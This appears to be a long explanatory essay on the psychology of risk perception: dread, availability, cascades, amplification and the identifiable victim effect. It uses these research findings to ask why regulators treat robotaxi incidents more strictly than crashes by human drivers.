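In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) gave the same list and almost the same questions to 75 American adults recruited online in August 2013. After 35 years, people still ranked the 30 activities by risk in nearly the same order. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean they were identical. The nine qualities again reduced to two factors.

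The factors had changed, though. The dread factor now accounted for 37% of the variation, up from 21%, and the unknown factor for 47%, down from 59%. Lack of control had moved from the unknown factor to the dread factor, and involuntary exposure now belonged about equally to both. Nuclear power, extreme on both factors in 1978, had fallen to tenth of the 30 activities on unknown risk. Commercial aviation had become less dreaded but still ranked second on dread. Both samples were too small for a formal comparison of the factors, so these shifts are only rough indications.

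The table shows the average ratings for three of the technologies in 2013, on scales from 1 to 7.

| A rating of 7 means that | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is involuntary | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Harm is delayed | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| The people exposed do not know the risk | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Science does not know the risk | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
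| Skill or care can prevent harm | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| The risk is old and familiar | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| It kills many people at once | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| People dread it | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Participants rated flying and driving as about equally voluntary and familiar. They dreaded flying more, and they thought it killed more people at once and left less room for personal skill. Cars still scored above the average for all 30 activities (3.2) on killing many people at once, although a fatal car crash usually kills one person. Some participants may have been thinking of the national total of road deaths.

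People seem to tolerate road deaths even though they don't think cars are safe enough. The survey's instructions described an unacceptable risk as one that called for serious action, such as legislation. Participants who rated the risks first said cars would have to be about eight times safer to be acceptable, and those who rated the benefits first said about five times. Nuclear power had to be between two and three times safer, while commercial aviation could be slightly more dangerous than it was. Only police work and skiing needed more improvement than cars. The skiing result is strange, and each group had only about 40 people, so the exact multiples mean little, but most participants evidently found the number of road deaths unacceptable. Drivers are probably regulated leniently more because they resist particular restrictions, such as the 1974 seat-belt rule, than because they are generally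 satisfied with road safety.

The effect of novelty was less clear than the usual account suggests. Participants judged hazards high on unknown risk to be less dangerous, and those high on dread to be more dangerous by about the same amount. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed the nine qualities separately, newer activities did seem riskier. The study covered only 30 activities and the qualities overlapped, so it can't settle the matter. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who reviewed several decades of this research, concluded that novelty has little influence on perceived risk. But the participants were rating the chance of death, and a person can think a new machine is unlikely to kill anyone and still want officials to watch it closely.

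The two factors also appeared in a larger and more recent survey, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025). It asked 382 people about 24 activities, including nine new ones that reflected current concerns such as global warming and fake news. Each participant rated both benefits and risks, whereas the earlier surveys had given these tasks to different people. People who saw a large benefit in an activity usually saw little risk in it. If this holds for robotaxis, people who find them convenient will tend to think them safe, whether or not they have seen any crash data.

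### Averages and individuals

The main criticism of this research is that it averages participants' ratings. If half the participants dread vaccinations and the other half hardly think about them, the average puts vaccination in the middle of the scale, where nobody placed it. Averaging removes these disagreements, so the averages follow a more regular pattern than any one person's answers. The two factors then appear to explain more about people's fears than they really do.

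Studies of individual answers partly support the criticism. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found clear evidence for the two factors in the averages but only modest evidence in individual answers. For *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, England. They found that people's ratings of the same hazard differed widely, and that some of the strong connections between qualities disappeared without averaging. Most of the qualities still predicted which risks a person considered serious. Sjöberg is more critical, arguing that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained.

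Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) offered a partial defence in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. They pointed out that researchers who stopped averaging had usually also changed the question, from why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles to why one person fears nuclear power more than another does. Using a survey in Santiago, Chile, Bronfman and colleagues separated the two changes and found that each reduced the qualities' explanatory power by a similar amount.

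The defence is relevant here because unequal regulation is a difference between hazards, and the two factors are best at comparing hazards. But even with averaged data, they are a weak guide to policy. In the 2013 survey, they explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk but only 21% of the variation in how much risk people would accept, which is closer to what a regulator has to decide.

### Probability neglect

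The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is.

Part of his evidence came from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful electric shock. The typical student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the typical payments were $7 and $10. Making the penalty 99 times more likely raised the typical payment 18-fold, but the same change in the chance of a shock raised the payment by less than half.

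Sunstein also asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from their drinking water. Students who faced a risk ten times greater offered less than three times as much on average. This was true even when he described the cancer in neutral terms, which suggests that people handle small probabilities badly in general and that strong emotion makes the problem worse.

Waymo's figures show how large a difference in risk a person could overlook through probability neglect. About 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles works out to one for every 18 million five-mile rides. At the rate Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers would have one in a little under a million rides. Both chances are tiny, and someone who thinks only about being in a terrible crash will treat them as the same. Probability neglect can therefore explain why a large safety improvement fails to reassure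 people. It does not explain why they would fear the robotaxi more than the human driver, unless something about the robotaxi makes its crashes more upsetting to imagine.

### Road deaths after September 11

The best-known attempt to count the deaths that dread can cause covers the months after September 11, 2001. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, uses "dread risk" in a narrower sense, to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once. He argued that fear of such an event led Americans to fly less after the attacks, that some of them drove instead, and that more people died because driving is more dangerous than flying.

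Gigerenzer first estimated that 353 more people than usual died on American roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the number killed aboard the four hijacked planes. He compared those months with the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the count to a full year and put the total at about 1,600.

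Other estimates are higher. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and found 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. Using the first eight months of 2001 as a baseline gives 1,018 extra deaths in the last three. Both methods give roughly 1,000 extra deaths for those three months, for which Gigerenzer first found 353.

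The choice of baseline matters because about 42,000 people died on American roads that year, and even the largest estimate of extra deaths is less than 6% of that number. A small error in the expected total can therefore greatly change the estimate. *Driving Deaths and Injuries Post-9/11* compared the 20 days after September 11 in 2000, 2001 and 2002 and found no clear change in the fatality rate, though minor injuries were more common in 2001 than in 2002. However, 20 days is a very short time in which to detect an effect of this size.

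*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply that reuses the title of Gigerenzer's first article, raises the more basic objection that he commits the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures. National totals can show that flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but not that the people who gave up flying were the ones who drove more, or that they were involved in the fatal crashes.

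*9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) compared changes in driving and road deaths across US regions after the September 11 attacks. Deaths rose most where driving had increased most, as would be expected if people who feared flying drove instead. Driving increased most where people had good opportunities to drive, and this explained the regional pattern better than closeness to New York did. Fear may have made people want to avoid planes, but whether they drove instead depended on how easily they could. Some may also have driven to avoid the new security queues.

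Road deaths therefore probably rose after the attacks, but the size of the rise and the share caused by fear are uncertain. No one could identify which of the victims would otherwise have flown. People could similarly go back to driving themselves after seeing a frightening video of a robotaxi, and any additional deaths would be counted in the ordinary road statistics.

### How well the theory fits a robotaxi

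Neither the 1978 survey nor its 2013 repetition included driverless cars, so any position for them on Slovic's map is a guess. Catastrophic potential doesn't describe them well, because a robotaxi injures or kills people one at a time. The main exception would be a faulty update or cyberattack that made many cars crash on the same day, just as many Waymo cars stopped together in the San Francisco power cut. Fatal outcomes don't describe them well either, since nobody died in the Santa Monica collision or the school-bus incidents.

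Lack of control fits better, but it does not seem to be the main reason for strict treatment. A robotaxi passenger cannot steer or brake, and people in the 2013 survey felt that they had much less control in a plane than in a car. However, a passenger in an ordinary taxi does not steer or brake either, and can only ask the driver to slow down, so regulators should be nearly as strict with taxis if control were what mattered most.

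Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but other people on the street don't choose to be exposed to it. The girl in Santa Monica had not agreed to share the road with a Waymo, but she had not agreed to share it with human drivers either. People have had a century to get used to the danger from human drivers, while residents may feel that a company has imposed the risk from robotaxis on them, especially in places like California where a city cannot refuse driverless cars.

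Of all the qualities, novelty fits driverless cars best. Most Americans have never ridden in one, and the cars' rate of fatal crashes is still uncertain. Other qualities of unknown risk fit less well because the injuries are immediate and visible, although the software's reasons for a mistake remain hidden. A robotaxi would probably score much higher than an ordinary car on unknown risk but only slightly higher on dread. According to Slovic, dread makes people want strict regulation, so these scores predict a fairly mild demand for it.

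Dread is therefore a weak explanation for the investigation in Santa Monica. It does not explain why regulators treated Cruise more harshly than Waymo, because both companies' cars had the same frightening qualities. The theory fits some other uses of AI much better. If a chatbot helped someone make a dangerous virus, the harm could be catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary, and its source would be new. The public's reaction to robotaxi crashes may be a poor guide to how it would respond to harm of that kind.

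In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about the risks of AI. The largest group, with 43% of adults, was concerned but pragmatic, and another 29% were extremely alarmed. The more a group worried about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, which complicates the idea that people fear AI and ignore the roads.

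Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that a person's worldview shapes their fears of many hazards. A simpler possible explanation is that some people choose the most worried answer to every question. Either way, the survey compares people with one another, so it cannot show why the average person might fear a robotaxi more than a human driver. It does suggest that many of the people most alarmed by AI would also support stricter rules for human drivers.

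The exception was a question comparing AI's driving with human driving. People's answers depended on how much they trusted AI and did not simply follow how concerned they were about it.

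## Availability, news coverage and the judged frequency of harm

Dread affects how bad a harm seems. People also judge how often a harm happens, usually without looking up figures. If news organisations report robotaxi crashes and ignore most crashes of ordinary cars, the public may conclude that robotaxis crash often, and officials may act on that belief. This explanation is popular, but some of the research behind it has held up poorly.

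### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, which they called the availability heuristic, usually works because common events are generally easier to remember than rare ones, but it leads to errors when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall.

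In one experiment, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but words that begin with K come to mind much faster than words with K in third place, such as "make". More than two-thirds of the participants chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that a letter appeared there twice as often as in third place. In another version, paying people for accurate answers did not improve their judgments.

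Availability changes how likely a harm seems, while dread changes how much people mind a harm of a given likelihood. Availability can also distort estimates of things nobody dreads, such as how many words begin with the letter K. A person can dread a reactor meltdown and still think it almost impossible. People can easily think of examples of car crashes, but respondents in the 2013 survey dreaded cars much less than planes.

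### Estimates of 41 causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the classic test on real hazards. The researchers gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, all in Oregon, 106 pairs drawn from a list of 41 causes of death. Participants said which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. Another 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from every cause. To give a sense of scale, the researchers told some of them that car crashes killed 50,000 people a year and told the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

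Participants could usually pick the more common cause of death when it killed at least twice as many people, but they made some very large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only about a fifth of each group chose strokes. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

The students' direct estimates were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Among causes with similar death tolls, the students gave higher figures for dramatic deaths than for what the researchers called "quiet killers". To see whether news coverage might be responsible, the researchers counted the deaths that the local paper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, reported on 184 days in 1975. It never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer.

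A rough measure of coverage is the number of deaths that probably occurred nationwide in 184 days divided by the number the paper reported. For homicide, 18,860 deaths a year is about 9,500 in 184 days. The paper reported 278, or one in 34. The table repeats the calculation for other causes. Its estimates come from the students who knew only the electrocution figure.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' average estimate | Deaths reported in 184 days | Share reported |
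|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 463 | 36 | Most |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 333 | 1 | 1 in 950 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 3,691 | 278 | 1 in 34 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 3,280 | 29 | 1 in 430 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,019 | 0 | None |
| Car crashes | 55,350 | 33,884 | 298 | 1 in 94 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 4,737 | 12 | 1 in 8,800 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 21,503 | 49 | 1 in 7,600 |

These shares come from one local paper, which probably reported a higher proportion of the deaths near Eugene than of those elsewhere. They also count deaths rather than stories, so they don't show how much the paper wrote about each one. For each death that occurred, it gave homicides about ten times as much space as car crashes.

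Americans' tolerance of road deaths does not seem to come from failing to think of those deaths or underestimating how common they are. The students' estimate for car crashes was too low, but it was almost six times what their other answers would predict for such a common cause. They thought crashes killed over 30 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore listed car crashes among the causes that people overestimate, along with tornadoes, floods and homicide.

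The researchers warned 30 students about availability, telling them that publicity and vividness distort such judgements, and asked them to resist the effect. These students did no better than students who had received no warning.

### Regression toward the mean

Part of the pattern would appear even if people had no particular bias. Suppose a class sits two equally difficult exams. The students with the lowest marks in the first tend to do a little better in the second, because some of them had bad luck the first time, and those with the highest marks tend to do a little worse. The same happens if the teacher starts with the second exam and looks back at the first. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and it occurs whenever two sets of numbers are imperfectly related.

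Estimated and actual deaths are two such sets. If a researcher picks out the causes that are actually rare, random errors will make the average estimate for them too high. If the researcher instead picks out the causes that people think are rare, the estimates will tend to be too low. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, asked 45 students in Germany for estimates and analysed the answers both ways. The pattern reversed, as the argument predicts, but the reversal was not perfectly symmetrical, so random error may not explain everything.

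Regression can explain why people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. It is a much weaker explanation for the gap between estimates of deaths from car crashes and from diabetes, which killed similar numbers of people. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested news coverage as one reason for this gap. They also suggested that students, being young, hear of more friends dying in crashes than from diabetes.

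Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested the effect of news coverage by reanalysing the original American data with the German data and a similar Swiss study. In all three countries, dramatic causes of death got more than their share of coverage, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated them relative to other causes. Together, the three studies favoured, by about seven to one, the view that people do not overestimate dramatic causes. The number of deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates more reliably than media coverage did.

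This seriously weakens the common claim that people simply take their estimates of danger from the news. People apparently know that newspaper coverage is a poor sample of how the people around them die. However, Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, which can be right even when their estimates are too high or too low. The participants were also estimating numbers of deaths, and as Pachur points out, coverage could still make people more concerned about a hazard or move it up the political agenda without changing how many deaths they think it causes.

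The finding may also be less reassuring for new technologies. Most adults know someone who has had a heart attack or a car crash, but hardly anyone knows someone injured by a robotaxi. Without personal examples, people have little to judge by except the news and other people's opinions.

### Robotaxis in the news and on the street

There is little evidence on news coverage of driverless crashes. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, wrote that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016. They said none of the other 40,200 American road deaths that year got the same attention. This is probably right, but they made the remark in a commentary and did not give a count of stories. Autopilot also required an attentive driver, so the car was not driverless.

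Even a careful count would show only that the coverage was unequal. To show that it misled people, researchers would also need to ask them, before and after a widely reported accident, how often robotaxis and human drivers crash, and check whether the answers moved away from the true rates. A rise in worry would not be enough, because a serious crash can be a good reason to worry more.

Some opposition to robotaxis comes from direct experience. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 comments from San Franciscans to the California Public Utilities Commission about paid driverless rides. Most of the commenters seem to have encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers, and few had ridden in one. They described cars that stopped for no visible reason, ran stop signs or blocked emergency vehicles. The last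 comments date from August 2023, so the Cruise dragging case that October could not have influenced them.

People who write to a regulator are not typical residents, and Nordhoff's keyword counts are crude. The software found no sentences about illegal driving, although the paper quotes several. Still, the comments suggest that availability can work through what people see on their own street. A stalled robotaxi is easy to recognise and remember, while a human driver who blocks a junction is soon forgotten. A resident who has watched a car run a stop sign has learned something true about it, even if the incident is weak evidence of its injury rate.

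### How an availability cascade works

People also form beliefs by watching one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this can turn a few memorable events into a public demand for regulation. In an availability cascade, news coverage and public concern increase each other until officials must act.

An availability cascade begins with an event that is easy to describe and picture. Reporters repeat the story, so more people can recall it and the danger seems more common. People then copy one another's beliefs. Suppose one resident near a factory has a worrying test result and tells the neighbours that the smoke is dangerous. A second resident has no evidence and trusts the first. A third has weak evidence that the smoke is harmless, but gives up that view because the other two disagree. A reporter who visits the street will find three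 worried residents, although only the first has evidence of danger.

Other people doubt the danger but stay silent or pretend to agree, because questioning it in public may make them look indifferent to sick children or friendly to the company. This makes the agreement look stronger than it is, which gives the next doubter even more reason to say nothing.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who try to start or steer such a process by influencing what the public hears. Companies can do the same, for instance by publicising a competitor's accident. Eventually legislators or agencies act, either because they share the belief or because they fear seeming careless. Their action brings more coverage and seems to confirm that the danger was real.

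### Love Canal

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 Hooker Chemical buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste in an unfinished canal there. It then sold the land to the local school board for a dollar, and a school and houses went up around the site. In the 1970s chemicals seeped into basements, and the local newspaper began to investigate.

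In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two living closest to the canal to leave. The state bought the nearest houses. Lois Gibbs, whose son went to the school, led a residents' association that campaigned to have everyone else moved too. The sociologist Allan Mazur later studied the coverage and argued that the sheer number of stories shaped how the public understood the problem.

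In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that a small study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had no comparison group from outside the neighbourhood, so it could not show that the waste was responsible. Frightened residents held two EPA officials in a house for several hours. Within days President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. That December Congress passed the Superfund law, which pays to clean up toxic waste sites across the country.

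Later research did not clearly support either side. A federal study found no more chromosome damage in residents than in people from elsewhere in Niagara Falls. A state study published in 2008 found that former residents' overall death rate was not unusual, but that women who had lived near the canal had more children with birth defects than expected. The numbers were small, so the study could have missed some harms and exaggerated others.

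People who think the response was an overreaction can cite the chromosome study, which caused a panic that its evidence did not justify. Others can reply that the waste had entered people's homes and that nobody in 1978 knew how much harm it would do. The later findings weaken the case for the second evacuation but support the original advice to pregnant women. A cascade can therefore draw attention to a real danger while exaggerating it, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that some cascades do good.

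Robotaxi incidents in California only partly fit the cascade model. The cat KitKat was a sympathetic victim, its death was widely covered, and a politician was ready to propose new rules, but the state did not restrict Waymo. In Santa Monica, the company's own report prompted the federal investigation, so the agency did not need public pressure to act. The model fits new laws better than investigations like this one, which an agency can open within days based on a filed form.

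### Why some large harms get little attention

The cascade model mainly explains how alarm grows. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives a broader account that also covers large harms that cause little alarm. It compares society to a stereo receiver, which can make a signal louder or quieter. Scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on some of the information about a hazard, leave out the rest and add an interpretation. Amplification is more likely when there is a lot of information, when experts disagree about it, or when it is dramatic or suggests a powerful symbol, such as a mushroom cloud. People's responses then have further consequences, including new rules, lawsuits and lost sales.

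Their main example of amplification is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released probably killed nobody, but the accident ruined the plant's owner financially and led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power. Some of the response may have added danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

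They call the opposite effect attenuation, and their examples are smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Attenuation can begin inside a government agency. In 1984 the EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that was also present in the fumes from leaded petrol. The agency concentrated on food and drinking water because the public was anxious about them, although it knew that the fumes were a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the danger in food and water but not in the air.

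Kasperson and colleagues also suggest why road deaths cause so little alarm. Almost every journey ends safely, so direct experience of driving is usually reassuring. This could explain why the students in Oregon ranked car crashes high among causes of death while most drivers feel safe, because people know that crashes kill many others but their own driving gives them little reason to expect one. New passengers may become comfortable with robotaxis in the same way, while people who only read about them do not. Public concern is also likely to be muted when chatbots do harm in private conversations.

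The account's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome, because alarm can be explained as society amplifying the risk and calm as society attenuating it. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and hoped that later work would turn it into a theory able to predict which hazards cause alarm. They also denied that there is a true level of risk that society distorts. But without an independent estimate of the danger, nobody can say whether a public reaction is too strong or too weak.

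### Telling an overreaction from a justified alarm

A good test of whether an alarm is excessive is whether the response was sensible given what people could have known at the time. Neither the amount of coverage nor the number of people already hurt can settle the question. The answer depends partly on how many independent pieces of evidence support the concern. Twenty separate violations, like those in Austin, are a pattern, while twenty news stories about the same school-bus video amount to one observation.

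Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What?* that every precaution creates some hazard of its own, and that availability helps determine which hazards people notice. If a city banned robotaxis after a frightening video and passengers took human-driven cars instead, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles, by Waymo's figures.

By this test, minor injuries to one child could justify the Santa Monica investigation, because it let the cars keep running while the agency found out whether they drove too fast near schools. Taking every Waymo off the road that week would have needed much stronger evidence, because it would have put some passengers back into more dangerous cars.

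## Identified victims and identified wrongdoers

Another common explanation for unequal regulation, besides dread and availability, concerns the people a hazard hurts rather than the hazard itself. One injured child may move the public more than 36,640 deaths do, because people can picture her but know the dead only as a total. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*, a claimed tendency to do more for a particular known person than for an equal or larger number of unknown people. Other researchers repeated two of the best-known experiments behind the effect and could not reproduce the results, though writers on risk often treat it as established.

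### A sick girl and a sales tax

The idea comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling on the value of preventing deaths. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Once people hear about her, he wrote, "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". If they hear instead that hospitals in Massachusetts will get worse without a sales tax, and that slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone will cry or send money. The tax might save many more people than the operation would, but nobody can say who they are.

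The usual real-world example of an identified victim attracting help is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who was trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. Cases like hers are weak evidence that identified victims generally attract more help, because people remember the appeals that succeeded. Many families publish the name and photograph of a sick child and raise very little.

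### Two deaths out of four, or out of 1,700

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, listed four differences between a child in a well and a statistical life that might explain why people are more generous to the child. People know a lot about her, so she is vivid. She will certainly die without help, whereas statistical deaths are only expected. The accident has already happened, so people are thinking about responsibility and blame. And she is the only person in danger, so rescuing her would save everyone at risk.

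The researchers tested each of these possible causes on 127 students and shoppers, using pairs of imaginary cases that differed mainly in that respect.

| Possible cause | What participants compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured motorist with no description, or a young secretary on her way to visit her parents | No significant difference |
| Certainty | Ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt, or about ten expected deaths from an allergy to it | Certain deaths mattered more, but only when people rated the cases separately |
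| Timing | Finding someone already exposed to a pesticide, or someone about to be | Prevention mattered more, again only in separate ratings |
| Share of the group saved | Saving all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange, or 25 of the 50,000 who die nationwide | A clear preference for saving 25 of 25 |

The preference for saving 25 of 25 persisted when people saw both programmes side by side and could tell that each would save the same number of lives. Of the 41 participants who compared them, 21 chose the interchange, 3 chose the national programme and 17 called them equal. People evidently thought the share of those at risk who would be saved was a good reason for choosing a programme, whereas once they noticed their preference for preventing deaths that were certain to occur, they dropped it. They may also have found it easier to believe that engineers could fix one interchange.

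A second study dealt with that objection by keeping the project the same. Jenni and Loewenstein asked visitors to Pittsburgh's airport how much priority the city should give to barriers and a footbridge at an intersection where two pedestrians died each year. Some read that these were 2 of the 4 people killed there in the past year. Others read that they were 2 of 112 road deaths in the region, or 2 of 1,700 in the state. Visitors who read "2 of 4" rated the priority about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who read "2 of 1,700". The difference between the versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

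In the second study, participants read a news story about a man or woman trapped in a garage after an earthquake and said how strongly they would support closing a busy highway to protect the victim. Making the victim more vivid, by adding a job, a family and a photograph, again made no significant difference. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be entirely a share-of-group effect. This troubled them because the group is largely a matter of description. Any road death, for example, can be described as one of one, one of four or one of 36,640.

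The share-of-group effect could make strict rules for robotaxis look unusually worthwhile. Waymo has had about three serious crashes in all its driverless miles. Preventing two of them would have removed most of the company's total but made no visible difference to the national figures. Any new technology starts with few accidents, so a rule that prevents a handful will seem to solve much of the problem. No one appears to have tested this with driverless cars, and the evidence from the Pittsburgh intersection is too modest to assume the effect applies to them.

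### Donations to a girl called Rokia

Loewenstein and Deborah Small later tested whether a victim's identity matters even when the share stays the same. Any detail about a victim may win sympathy by itself, so in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003) they gave no details. They changed only whether chance, or a charity, had already picked the person who would get the money.

In a laboratory game, every student started with $10 and half of them lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could give some to a loser, whom they knew only by a number. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, and students who decided before drawing it gave $2.12. The researchers assigned whole sessions to one version or the other but analysed each student separately, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than the statistics suggest.

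They then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need. Everyone read about the same four families. People who were told that the charity had already chosen one of the families, but not which one, gave an average of $2.93 out of the $5 they had just earned. Those who were told that it would choose one later gave an average of $2.33.

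The most famous experiment is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid 121 people $5 each for an unrelated survey and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Half saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read that the money would go to her. The others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims.

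Some participants in each group first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect, which contrasted the money sent to Jessica McClure with the weak response to the thousands of children who would die in car accidents that year. The lesson made giving more consistent by halving the average gift to Rokia, to $1.36, while the average gift to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

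If this result is right, answering a report about the girl in Santa Monica with figures for road deaths might make readers care less about her injury without making them care any more about the deaths. However, the experiment does not show why Rokia received more. It could be because she was one child rather than millions, because she had a face, or because $5 could make a visible difference to her. Sympathy was supposed to be the explanation, but people who read about her did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics.

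### Failures to replicate

In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect. They found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people helped. This figure may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

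In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same results, allowing for this bias. They estimated the correlation at 0.002, and the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations and found no sign that people offered more to Rokia than to the statistical victims.

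In the other well-known experiment, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israeli students in 2005 about paying for an expensive drug. The students were willing to give more when the patient was a single child with a name, age and photograph. Identifying eight sick children did not have the same effect. Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated the study with 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 for the analysis. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and said they would give about $3 of it on average, whether they read about one child or eight. Names and photographs made no difference. Participants offered somewhat less when the children had Russian names and nationality, so the experiment could detect at least some small differences.

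The psychologist Gilad Feldman worked on both replications. In a signed review of another team's research plan, he wrote that he had hoped to find a solid effect but had changed his mind because of the evidence. He also listed disappointing results from other researchers, so the doubts don't depend on one research group. Hajdi Moche and Daniel Västfjäll, for example, found no overall effect of identifying the victim in three studies with 1,508 people.

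A weakness of both replications is that the donations were hypothetical. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that what people say they would do often fails to predict what they do, and that this has been documented for donations. Because hypothetical donations cost nothing, many participants offer the maximum, which leaves less room for a photograph to raise the amount. In one of the versions Majumder and colleagues used, about 36% offered all $5.

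Hypothetical donations can still show whether a name or a face changes what people say they would give. The American study is therefore a fair test of the Israeli one, which also used hypothetical donations, but a less direct test of the Rokia experiment, where people held five real dollar bills. Neither replication can show how a photograph affects people when giving costs them money. The reanalysis is stronger evidence on that point because it does not depend on the new surveys.

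The average effect of a name or photograph is probably close to zero, although particular appeals may still work very well. The replications did not repeat the experiments that varied whether a charity had already chosen a family, or those on the share of a group saved. Those findings may still hold, but they come from small studies by some of the same researchers.

There is better evidence that people respond weakly to numbers. The Americans in the 2024 study offered no more for eight dying children than for one. This could help explain the muted response to road deaths when no victim is identified. If concern hardly rises between one death and eight, a national total of 36,640 may cause little more concern than a much smaller one.

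### Victims of human drivers have names too

Even a strong identifiable victim effect would not explain why regulators treat robotaxis differently, because the people human drivers kill are identifiable too. They are anonymous in the annual total, but they have names, photographs and families, and local news often reports their deaths. Jenni and Loewenstein mention a similar point by the economist Kip Viscusi, that every statistical victim is eventually identified.

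Campaigns for named victims of human drivers have sometimes changed the law. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. Four years later, Congress pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21. Her campaign could blame a particular kind of driver, which is not possible for most crashes.

The best-known victims of driverless cars have not prompted the strictest responses. People publicly mourned KitKat, a San Francisco cat killed by a Waymo car, but the state did not restrict the company's service. News reports at the time did not name the woman dragged by a Cruise car, yet her case led to the suspension of Cruise's fleet.

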